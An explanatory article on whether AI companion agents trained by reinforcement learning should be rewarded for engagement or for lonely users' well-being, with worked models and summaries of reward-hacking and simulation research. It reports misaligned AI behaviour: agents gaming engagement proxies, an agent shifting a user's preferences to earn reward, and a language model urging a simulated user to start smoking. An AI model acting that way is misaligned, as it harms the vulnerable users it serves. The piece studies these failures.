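# Rewarding engagement or well-being in learning agents that talk with lonely people

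## What does it mean to reward an agent for engagement or for well-being?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people turn to for company, friendship or romance rather than for help with a task. Many such systems learn from experience. The software tries out replies, records a score for what follows, and comes to favour the replies that score well. Developers choose the score and can tie it to how much someone uses the chatbot or to how that person fares over the following weeks. With lonely users, these two goals can conflict. Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (2026), simulated a lonely user and compared agents trained on each kind of score. Their study is the most direct test of the conflict, but it is a small workshop paper from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and much of the other evidence comes from related work that uses different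 terms for the same things.

### Reinforcement learning with one user

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a number in return. Suppose such a system, called the agent, sends a message every evening to a woman who has moved to a new city and knows nobody there. The state each evening is what she wrote yesterday, how many days she has gone without replying, and how lonely she is. The agent's action is the message it chooses. A comfort action, such as a warm half-hour chat about her day, eases her loneliness now but leaves its cause unchanged. A connection action helps her towards contact with other people, for example by suggesting that she accept a colleague's invitation. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state.

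After every step the reward function gives the agent a number. Training adjusts the policy so that the sum of these numbers over time becomes as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is tonight's reward and r₁ tomorrow's, the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward thirty days off counts for about 4% of its face value; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 74%. The horizon is how far ahead the adding-up runs. An agent with a horizon of one evening gains nothing from a friendship that she might form in three weeks, however highly its reward function scores friendships.

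*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes a chit-chat bot in these terms. The state is the conversation so far and the user's intent, the actions are responses, and the reward is user engagement. Engagement is measured in conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between bot and user in one sitting. Designers want this number to be small for a bot that completes tasks. Whether a high turn count is good therefore depends on what the user came for, and a lonely user may want a long talk or help to stop needing one.

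The agent receives her messages and the times she sent them, but her loneliness is a hidden part of the state that it can only estimate. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a simulation of a user and an agent, treats what the agent observes as the user's true emotional state plus random error. Random error is the milder problem because it averages out over many evenings. If she habitually writes that she is fine, the estimate is off in one direction, and more evenings of chat won't correct it.

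### Loneliness, passing and chronic

Loneliness is the distressing gap between the relationships a person wants and the relationships that person has. *A Temporal Perspective on Loneliness and Trustworthiness Judgments in Everyday Life* (Merscher and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Perlman and Peplau (1982). *Neurocomputational mechanisms of maladaptive behaviors in loneliness* (Bellucci, Imada and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant, perceived isolation caused by unsatisfying relationships. Both definitions concern a feeling, so a person can be very lonely at a crowded party or live alone without being lonely. An agent that counted someone's phone calls would be measuring isolation, and could be quite wrong about that person's loneliness.

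Psychologists also distinguish passing loneliness from chronic loneliness. In the theory that Merscher and colleagues work from, passing loneliness is a signal, like hunger, that makes a person watchful and prompts her to seek company. If her attempts to reconnect fail, the watchfulness can become a habit of interpreting other people negatively. She then withdraws, which keeps her lonely.

Their own data fit part of this account. For two weeks, 114 people, mostly women in their early twenties, answered questions on their phones twice a day. Participants with a higher stable level of loneliness judged their social encounters more negatively and trusted the people in them less. Feeling lonelier than usual at one prompt did not predict harsher judgements at the next. The sample is narrow, and the paper was still awaiting peer review when it appeared in May 2026. If the pattern holds, it makes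 the agent's problem harder. An evening of comfort may be enough for a user in a passing lonely mood, but a chronically lonely user who follows a connection action may judge the resulting encounter badly, so good advice looks like a failure that night.

Bellucci and colleagues add that most research treats loneliness as an individual's problem, although it is partly caused by how societies are organised. An agent that can only message one person does not address those societal causes.

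### What each reward can count

An engagement reward scores how much people use the system, and the simplest versions count minutes or messages. The classic case is XiaoIce, a companion that Microsoft released in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) describes social chat as a decision process of the kind above, optimised for expected turns per session. The average reached 23 turns. Return visits measure engagement over a longer period, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) mentions sessions per user as a usual sign of long-term engagement. Subscription renewals could also serve as a reward, since companion platforms sell consumer subscriptions, as *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) notes.

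*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the language models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers trained additional models to predict, for each reply, whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react to the reply with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback on it.

In this literature, "long-term engagement" means continued use over a long period. Counting visits six months from now does not by itself turn a reward for visits into a reward for well-being.

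A well-being reward scores how the user fares. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls for language models optimised for users' long-term well-being. It defines well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, rather than improving their mood in the moment. Its candidate outcomes include less regret, steady progress towards the user's goals, better self-regulation and better relationships, and it suggests that providers ask about these in opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later. For the woman in the new city, the obvious candidates are a lower score on a loneliness questionnaire after some weeks and more contact with people she wants to see.

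Thumbs-up ratings and mood after a chat fall between engagement and well-being. Neither measures how much a user talks to the agent, since she may like a two-line reply and close the app. But a thumbs-up rates only one message, and her mood at the end of a chat, though part of her well-being, comes too early to show whether anything in her life has changed. Anderson and colleagues give the examples of an athlete whose training hurts but does her good, and a person who enjoys snacking and scrolling while knowing they do her no good. Either signal can also be used to pursue engagement or well-being. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-up, together with predicted continuation, to select training examples for a model whose stated purpose was higher engagement.

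| Signal | What it scores | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on after a reply | Engagement | Within minutes |
| Minutes or messages in a chat | Engagement | When the chat ends |
| Return visits | Engagement | The next day or week |
| Subscription renewal | Engagement | At the end of the billing period |
| Thumbs-up | Approval of one reply | At once |
| Mood after a chat | Feeling at that moment | When the chat ends |
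| Regret, or progress towards the user's goals | Well-being | After days to months |
| Contact with people the user wants to see | Well-being | After weeks |
| Loneliness questionnaire | Well-being, if repeated over weeks | After weeks |

### Proxy rewards

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that a developer rewards in place of what the developer wants. The right-hand column of the table largely explains why developers use them. Anderson and colleagues describe the difficulty as credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a late result. If the woman is less lonely in June, dozens of messages may have contributed, or none. Her reaction to tonight's message comes the same night and is a response to that message alone, so training drifts towards optimizing for her immediate reactions.

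*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes experiments in which language models learn by talking with simulated users. In one environment, the proxy reward measures the user's immediate satisfaction, while the true reward reflects whether the advice benefits the user in the long term. In one example, a simulated 23-year-old user who hopes to become a fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin. The language model praises the idea and urges the user to start.

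Engagement is clearly a poor proxy for well-being. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents XiaoIce's high turn counts and long sessions as proof of its value in users' daily lives. The longest session it lists for China lasted 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. That user may have enjoyed the conversation, but the figures would look the same for someone who could not stop. XiaoIce's designers did not pursue engagement without limit, since late at night the bot can gently encourage the user to sleep.

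A proxy may also be a real step towards the goal, as when a chat lifts a lonely user's mood enough for her to ring a friend. Rewarding that step can still go wrong, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a small constructed example. The agent can stay at an intermediate goal indefinitely, while reaching the final goal brings one large reward and then a very long stretch in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a little reward for the intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average reward stays there. The example is abstract, and the result depends on the long stretch after the final goal. A companion rewarded for engagement may well face something similar, because a user who has found friends may stop writing.

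### Why lonely users are a hard case

A lonely user comes back to an agent because of her loneliness, which the agent is supposed to reduce. If it succeeds, she writes less often and looks like a lost customer in the company's figures. A map doesn't create this conflict, because people keep needing it however good it is. Anderson and colleagues make the general point that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued interaction even where less of it would be better. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, go further and argue that companion products can exploit some users' loneliness through design choices meant to maximise engagement. Their paper is a work of critical theory, and the claim needs other kinds of evidence.

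Falling use is not necessarily good news. A user who stops writing may have made friends, switched to a rival app or given up in disgust. One who keeps writing may be stuck, or getting steady help that she finds nowhere else. A developer cannot distinguish these cases from usage figures alone. Reversing the sign of an engagement reward would not fix it either, because an agent rewarded for short chats could learn to be cold.

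Relieving loneliness may also have a drawback. If passing loneliness drives people to look for company, relieving it without company could weaken that drive. Neuroscience News' *Loneliness Drives Teens to Seek Rewards*, a press summary, describes an experiment in which a few hours of isolation sharply raised teenagers' motivation to seek rewards. On a day when they could use phones or laptops for social contact, they reported less loneliness and the rise was smaller. The smaller rise is not clearly a loss, because the same drive can lead to risky behaviour when no company is available. The experiment also covered only hours and involved no AI companion, so it shows at most that the mechanism is plausible. Finding out what months with an AI do to lonely people would require studies of those people.

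### What designers build in and what agents learn

A company can build for engagement before any agent learns anything. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness*, treat the harms of companions as a technological problem, and argue from existing research that many of them are foreseeable and preventable results of design choices. Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*, summarises the four choices that they connect with the aim of maximising engagement:

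- Developers give companions human-like features, such as customised voices and avatars.
- They use reinforcement learning to make the companion consistently affirm the user's behaviour, feelings and opinions.
- They train it to draw out personal disclosures and to answer with invented ones of its own, on the theory that disclosure breeds intimacy.
- They add game-like incentives, including small purchases and bonuses for daily chatting.

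Raedler and colleagues expect emotional dependence to follow, along with addictive habits where the incentives are game-like. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) cites earlier work describing a similar sequence, in which features that create a sense of social presence lead to engagement and then to attachment. An agent could learn from its reward to affirm users, and perhaps to trade confidences with them. Avatars and daily bonuses come from the product team, so changing only the reward leaves them in place. Raedler and colleagues accordingly propose several remedies outside training, including interface notices that a companion is no substitute for people, time limits, and screening for vulnerable users.

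An agent that learns during use keeps adjusting its policy while it talks with people. If offering comfort gets the woman to reply tonight, the agent becomes more likely to offer comfort tomorrow. Developers usually train a language model before release and then keep its policy fixed during use. Her reply tonight can enter the conversation history, and in that sense the state, but it doesn't change the policy.

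Training before release can draw on several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. A developer can also use logs of real conversations, or a user simulator, a program that stands in for a person and responds to comfort however its design makes it respond. At Meta, Nie and colleagues deployed a model, collected conversations, trained reward models on them, updated the chat model and deployed it again, through 15 versions. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging, and users' behaviour was a secondary source. In week-long controlled tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on the measure of breadth and 19.4% on depth. Users as a group shaped each new version, and no single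 user's progress or decline affected it much.

The time horizon differs as well. An agent that messages one person daily could in principle learn that an awkward suggestion in March leads to a friendship in April. Training that scores one reply at a time can't teach it that connection, but can still produce a habit of comforting, because each comforting reply can score well on its own. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, and a rater who sees only that evening has no reason to mark it down. Over several weeks, the same answer can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, an effect that scores for single replies don't measure.

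## Why do the two rewards lead an agent to act differently?

The model below shows how comfort that scores well every evening can leave a user worse off within a week. Its numbers are invented for this illustration. It has the same structure as the simulation by Adorno and colleagues, in which loneliness drifts over time and repeated comfort adds to accumulated harm, but it is small enough to work by hand.

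### Five days with a lonely user

The woman in the new city wakes each morning with a loneliness L, on a scale from 0 to 10, and an accumulated harm H. On the first morning L is 6 and H is 0. Each evening the agent takes one of two actions:

- A comfort action holds her in conversation for 10L minutes. It lowers L by 2 for that evening only, and adds 1 to H.
- A connection action holds her for 4L minutes. It gives no relief that evening, but L is lower by 1 from the next morning on.

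Each night L also rises by 0.2 + 0.1H, where H is the value after the evening's action. If the agent comforts her on the first evening, they talk for an hour and her loneliness drops from 6 to 4, but by morning the relief has gone and L is 6.3. If the agent suggests that she accept her colleague's invitation, they talk for 24 minutes, and L stays at 6 that evening and is 5.2 by morning.

The table shows two agents that each repeat one action every day. Under constant connection, her evening loneliness equals her morning loneliness, so one column shows both.

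| Day | Comfort: minutes | Comfort: morning L | Comfort: evening L | Connection: minutes | Connection: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 63 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 20.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 67 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 72 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 78 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 340 | | 24.0 | 88.0 | 22.0 |

On the sixth morning L is 8.5 after constant comfort and 2.0 after constant connection.

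### Rewarding minutes

With minutes as the reward, comfort earns 340 over the five days and connection earns 88. The agent therefore chooses comfort, and a more patient agent would too, although patience usually favours investment. On any evening, comfort brings 6L more minutes than connection. It also leaves her lonelier than connection would, by 1.1 points the next morning, 1.2 the morning after, and so on. Every later conversation, of either kind, lasts longer when L is higher. So comfort earns more that night and on every later night, and discounting can shrink the later gains but not reverse them. Agents with γ = 0 and γ = 0.999 both comfort her every day. Only changing the reward or the permitted actions, for example by penalising or capping comfort, would alter the choice.

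The two rewards lead to different behaviour if lonelier people talk to the agent for longer. If a woman instead used the agent more after making new friends, say to plan her weekends, an agent rewarded for engagement could learn to encourage friendships, provided it gave enough weight to future rewards.

### Rewarding lower loneliness

A well-being reward could instead be minus her loneliness each evening, so an evening at 4 scores −4. In the model, this reward measures her loneliness perfectly. If the agent must pick one action and repeat it for four days, comfort still has the higher total, −18.2 against −19.2 for connection. Over five days, connection has the higher total, −22.0 against −24.0 for comfort.

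An agent that can mix comfort and connection scores higher than one that always does the same thing. The best five-day plan is to suggest connection for three evenings and comfort her on the last two, for a total of −19.1. Those last two comfort actions do as much harm as any others, but the harm comes after the five days being counted. On the sixth morning her loneliness is 4.3 and H is 2, which makes her more than twice as lonely as if the agent had kept suggesting connection. Any fixed end date has this effect, and developers create one whenever they train an agent on simulated users for a set number of days.

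The general rule is easy to find, because each action shifts later mornings by the same amount whatever else the agent does. Say that k evenings remain in the count after tonight. Comfort gains 2 points tonight. Connection gains 1 point on each of the k later evenings. It also avoids a unit of harm that would have added 0.1 to the first of them, 0.2 to the second and so on, or 0.05k(k+1) in all. Connection is the better choice when

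k + 0.05k(k+1) > 2.

With one evening left the sum is 1.1, and with two it is 2.3. An agent that always looks only as far as tomorrow will comfort her every evening, just as it would if its reward were minutes. If it counts one more evening, it connects every time. A well-being reward with a short horizon can thus lead to the same actions as an engagement reward, even though it measures the right thing.

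Discounting does the same thing more gradually. With no end date, and ignoring the ends of the scale, the gain from one connection action is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which sums to γ/(1−γ). The avoided harm is 0.1(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), which sums to 0.1γ/(1−γ)². Connection wins when

γ/(1−γ) + 0.1γ/(1−γ)² > 2,

that is, for a daily discount factor above about 0.61. Ignoring the ends of the scale matters little near that value. Constant comfort would carry her past 10 on the eighth morning and constant connection would carry her to 0 on the ninth, and by then a reward counts for only about 2% of its face value.

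An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.61 is very impatient, and a factor of 0.9 is well above the threshold. But a developer could set a factor that looks patient and still get an agent that comforts her, because the discount may apply to each message instead of each day. At 0.99 per message and fifty messages a day, a reward one day away is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, which is below the threshold.

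Changing the model's assumptions moves the threshold:

| Version of the model | Connection wins when daily γ exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.61 |
| No accumulated harm | 0.67 |
| Connection works only half the time | 0.70 |
| No accumulated harm, and connection helps only from the fourteenth evening after the suggestion | 0.89 |

Removing accumulated harm entirely barely changes the result. In this model, comfort leaves her worse off mostly because she misses out on progress, so a finding that companions do no lasting damage would not by itself remove the conflict. Delay matters far more. Friendships take weeks to form, and in the last row an agent with a daily factor of 0.9 only just favours connection. The slower the benefit, the more it matters that the follow-ups Anderson and colleagues propose come weeks after a conversation instead of days.

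### What a longer horizon can add

Lengthening the horizon helps in the model because her wishes stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose actions can change what a person wants. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first he hates them and rates one −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates later ones +100 each. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever its horizon is longer than two steps, so a shorter horizon would protect him.

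The example applies fairly directly to loneliness, because the gap between the relationships a person wants and those she has can close from either side. An agent with a long horizon and a reward for low reported loneliness could help her find friends, or it could teach her to want fewer. If the second is easier, a longer horizon makes it more attractive, and her questionnaire scores would still look very good. Scoring every outcome by what she wanted on the first day doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences, which would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought if the patient endorsed them at the start.

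They show that under weak conditions a sufficiently long horizon always gives an agent of Bob's kind some incentive to influence the user, while shortening the horizon can create other such incentives. *MONA* (2025) proposes a short horizon as a safeguard because it removes an agent's incentive to spend several steps setting up a way to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted. The paper gives no guarantee, however, and it includes a decision problem in which a less short-sighted agent earns a lower total. Long schemes and delayed harm are both dangers with a lonely user, and a short horizon protects only against the first, so the horizon alone cannot settle how the agent behaves.

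### When the reward leaves something out

The worked model has one user and two actions. Three theoretical papers examine how generally rewarding a measurable proxy leads an agent away from what a person wants, but each relies on assumptions that may not hold for a lonely user.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system with a proxy reward that includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but a shared limit, such as time or money, prevents the system from raising all of them indefinitely. The paper's first theorem shows that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

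A minimum might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any level one cares to name:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to each attribute are enough for this, given some technical conditions.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

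When these conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on the training algorithm or on which attributes are included, as long as some are missing.

In the paper's example, the designers of a content platform care about advertising revenue from watch time, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is hard to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that puts everything into the two rewarded attributes ends with about 7.1 of each and a utility of 14.1. The early rise is worrying because a company that checked only the first weeks would see an improvement.

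For a companion agent, the obvious shared limit is the user's evenings. The reward includes minutes with the agent but not time with friends, and an hour spent on one can't be spent on the other. Yet the competition may be weaker than the theorem requires. A woman who would otherwise watch television gives up no time with friends by chatting with the agent, and a good conversation may give her the confidence to call one. The second condition is also doubtful in its strict form, because a loneliness scale stops at 10 and she can delete the app. The theorem also assumes that her utility function stays fixed, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues drop.

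In one respect her case is worse than the theorem's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the attribute left out of the reward declines only because it uses up a resource. In the five-day model no resource is scarce, but the agent still makes her lonelier, because loneliness makes her talk with it for more minutes.

They also prove that the system can bring steady gains if the person keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This holds only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. An outsider revising a companion's reward would need to see the user's loneliness change as it happens, but loneliness is hidden and changes slowly.

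### When one reward can safely replace another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a developer can optimise a proxy without any risk of making things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has a higher proxy total than another but a lower true total. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy total can never lower the true one.

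In the five-day model, whether the two rewards agree depends on how many days it runs. The agent here can choose only constant comfort or constant connection, and the true reward is minus evening loneliness. Over four days, comfort scores higher on both minutes (262 to 76.8) and the true reward (−18.2 to −19.2), so the rewards are unhackable on these two policies. Over five days, they rank the policies differently. A developer who tested for only four days would miss this and conclude that minutes were a safe proxy.

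Real agents have many more than two policies. A policy can comfort on 70% of evenings, or on 71%, or on 90% of the evenings after a bad day. Skalse and colleagues prove that once an agent can vary its probabilities freely, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's expected total is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If two rewards value those visits differently, some small shift in the probabilities raises one sum and lowers the other. The same result holds even among only the policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy.

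For any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though finding one takes care. In the paper's simplest case, a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally. Rewarding it for any two of them is safe. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though those two rooms together matter more. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room included. Rewarding a companion agent for minutes of conversation fails that test badly if the user's loneliness matters more to her than the length of the chat.

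The proofs cover a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, whereas a conversation with a person has no practical limit on its states. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never find. For example, a policy by which a dishwashing robot solved climate change would make its reward hackable, even though the robot will not do this by accident. They stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. This is weak reassurance for a lonely user, because the policy that harms her is a warm chat every evening, which is about the first thing that a companion agent learns to do.

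A later definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, is somewhat less strict. As stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, so that the proxy is reasonable to optimise. Hacking then occurs when the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

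Minutes meet both parts of the definition in the five-day model. The reference agent flips a coin each evening. With this agent, longer chats go with lower loneliness because comfort produces both, and the correlation across the five days is about 0.47. An analyst would reasonably conclude from that data that engagement is good for the user. But the agent that maximises minutes scores −24.0, which is worse than the coin-flipping agent's average of −23.0.

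### When what people do is not what they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models a platform whose only goal is the user's happiness, which it infers from how long she stays. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a considered side, which looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. The paper counts the considered side's judgement as what she really wants.

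Four numbers describe a visit. Each item is worth v to her on average while she still wants more. After each item she still wants more with probability q. With probability p the item is so moreish that she goes on to the next one regardless. And W is what she could have got from doing something else in the time that one item takes. If she visits, her expected gain is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

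and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that she wants. The second covers the part where she is hooked and merely losing time. If the expected gain is negative, she stays away. Some invented values, with v = 2 throughout, show what the formulas imply:

| q | p | W | Items per visit | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
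| 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |

Visits in the second and third rows are the same length, but she gains three times as much from one as from the other. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which kind of visit it is providing. In the fourth row, the platform has made its content as moreish as it can without losing her, and she gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change. As moreishness increases, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly quits.

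Maximising engagement comes close to maximising her gain if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When the two goals favour different content, the most engaging content is either more moreish than the best content for her, or has less value per item but keeps her interested for longer. A companion could make its messages more moreish by ending each one with a question that she feels she must answer. It could also give her less value per message by taking three weeks over a worry that one frank talk would have settled.

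The model's basic idea fits a lonely user, since many people stay up talking to a chatbot and regret it, but several of its assumptions fit her less well. Content in the model does not adapt to the user, whereas an agent that learns during use can discover what keeps her talking. The model also assumes that her considered side can accurately estimate what visits do for her, but slow harm is easy to miss when every evening brings relief. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their user is static and that habit formation may matter a good deal, and there is some sign that it does. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users over time, stronger early engagement predicted stronger later engagement, which went with lower well-being. This is only a correlation, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more.

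The model's most consequential assumption is that W stays fixed. A high W protects the user, because she leaves when she has a good alternative. But an evening without the agent may be worth little to someone who knows nobody. When W is halved, as in the last row of the table, the platform can hold her for eight items instead of four before she gives up. Staying is rational for her, because the agent is better than her alternative.

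The agent may also affect her alternative. Friends drift away from someone who is always busy in the evening. The watchfulness that comes with loneliness, which the dissertation *Loneliness and the Ambiguous Social World* (2026) also describes, can make an evening out worth less to her. The best evidence that W can change comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which participants gave up AI for two weeks. They became less lonely and saw more of other people, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the extra contact partly explained the drop in loneliness. Their mood and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly.

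If regular use lowers W, each month with the agent makes leaving it less attractive, and the user may never make the abrupt exit that limits engagement in the model.

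## What have simulations of lonely users shown?

Arithmetic is enough to find the best policy in the models above, but a learning agent has to find it by trial and error and may fail, so researchers also run simulations. They write a user simulator, train an agent on it for many steps, and examine the behaviour it learns. Few simulations pair a learning agent with a lonely user, so most of the useful evidence comes from models of social media, of exercise, and of how loneliness spreads among people with no AI system involved.

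### One lonely user, two rewards

In the simulation by Adorno and colleagues, which has the same structure as the five-day model, agents trained on engagement learned to favour immediate relief and did not improve the user's underlying state. They did not necessarily make that state worse, although a rising harm variable suggests they did. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, equations or learning algorithm, so it supports a conclusion about the direction of the effect but not its size.

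The five-day model suggests checking two settings. One is how far ahead the well-being group looked, since a short horizon could erase the difference between the two groups. The other is the strength of accumulated harm, since engagement-trained agents might serve the user almost as badly with the harm variable at zero.

Adorno and colleagues conclude that designers should replace engagement proxies with well-being objectives or with reward inference, which means working out what someone values from what they do or say. Their comparison bears directly on well-being objectives but less directly on reward inference. Reward inference is difficult here because a woman who chats for an hour every evening appears to value chatting, even if it may not be good for her.

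### Maslow's gridworld

That reading rests on an assumption economists call revealed preference, that people's choices show what they want. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) objects that this assumption makes addiction impossible by definition. One of his examples is a lonely person scrolling through a social media feed, which brings immediate comfort but does little to meet the need to belong. He built a small simulated world, Maslow's gridworld, to show how engagement can diverge from meeting a person's needs.

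One simulated person moves around an eight-by-eight grid. The person has five needs: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. These come from Maslow's hierarchy, a theory in which people attend to basic needs before higher ones. Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that falls by 1 every step. Some cells raise the level of one need. Each of these cells has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the person, and a replenishment rate, which is how well it meets the need. Standing on the cell adds seven times the replenishment rate to the need's level at every step.

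The person follows fixed rules. They attend to the most basic unmet need, walk to the most salient cell they know of for it, and stay until the need is full or a more basic one has run down to zero. If they know of no such cell, they explore. They remember where cells are and how salient each one is, but not how well each one worked.

Lehman compared two worlds. In the supportive world, a cell's salience is proportional to its replenishment rate, so the most attractive cell is also the most useful. The adversarial world has extra belonging cells that are more salient and replenish more slowly. Simple arithmetic on his rules shows what that does to someone whose need for belonging starts at zero:

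| Replenishment rate | Change in belonging per step | Steps to fill the need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cell) | +6 | 17 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | 40 |
| 0.25 | +0.75 | about 133 |
| 1/7 | 0 | never |

Physical needs fall from full to empty in 100 steps. At a rate of 0.25, the person must therefore leave before belonging is full, and belonging drains again while they are away. The person rarely gets to address esteem or self-actualisation.

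Lehman measured flourishing as the average number of needs met. Over 40 runs, flourishing was lower and engagement was higher in the adversarial world, and flourishing fell further as he reduced the replenishment rate of the extra cells. The differences were highly significant (p < 0.00001), but in a simulation a tiny p-value means only that the runs agree with one another, and adding runs usually makes it smaller.

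In a second experiment, Lehman kept the simulated person's rules fixed and let a search procedure design the world. It kept a population of 30 candidate worlds, scored them, discarded the worse half, and made new ones by mixing and slightly altering the survivors. The procedure could change the number of cells of each kind, and the salience and replenishment rate of the extra belonging cells, which started out identical to ordinary ones.

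When the search was scored on flourishing, it produced belonging cells that were both attractive and highly effective. Engagement rose too, because the person spent less time wandering and more time meeting needs. When the search was scored on engagement, flourishing and engagement rose together at first, then diverged. The search ended with many salient belonging cells that hardly replenished anything. Cells for the basic needs were also common in the finished worlds, so the person could meet those needs quickly and return to the belonging cells. Meeting someone's other needs well can therefore help keep them engaged.

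In a later set of searches, worlds optimised for engagement met 2.38 of the five needs on average, and worlds optimised for flourishing met 3.40. Lehman also tried a third score, in which a language model read a log of the person's activities and judged whether the person was growing. Those worlds met 3.60 needs. A thorough search for flourishing would meet at least as many needs as a search for anything else, so the third score probably did better only because the searches were short. The result still suggests that a rough outside judgement can be a much better target than engagement, at least in a world this simple.

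The gridworld has no equivalent of accumulated harm. A person in the poor belonging cells loses only the time they would have spent on better cells and higher needs. The equivalent in studies of AI companions is displacement, where time with an AI replaces time with people. The gridworld therefore supports a similar conclusion to the simulation by Adorno and colleagues, but without the assumption that comfort is harmful in itself.

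The simulation's optimisation also works differently from that of a companion that adapts to one user. The search redesigns the whole world between runs, much as a company releases successive versions of a product, and no agent chooses actions in response to what the person has just done. The simulated person also never learns, so they return to the same cell however often it has disappointed them, whereas real people sometimes notice and stop.

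Lehman uses Maslow's theory as an example of a richer account of people than revealed preference, without claiming that the theory is true. He also points out that the gridworld rests on two assumptions, that flourishing can be measured and that it is safe to optimise. He says neither holds outside the simulation, partly because a system that maximised someone's well-being could override their choices.

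### A user who can learn

Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulate a social media user who learns from experience. The user moves among four states: Healthy, Neutral, Recommender Interaction and Aftereffects. Short use brings moderate rewards with little penalty, but prolonged use risks the aftereffects. A recommender system chooses among four kinds of content and is rewarded for engagement, measured by whether the user accepts its recommendation. It gives recent responses more weight so that it can follow changing tastes.

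The user learns in two ways. The habitual part repeats whatever has paid off before. The planning part builds a model of how one state leads to another and works out the consequences of each choice. If Q is the user's estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring, then

Q = βQ(planning) + (1 − β)Q(habit),

where β runs from 0, pure habit, to 1, pure planning. Bolis and colleagues ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings.

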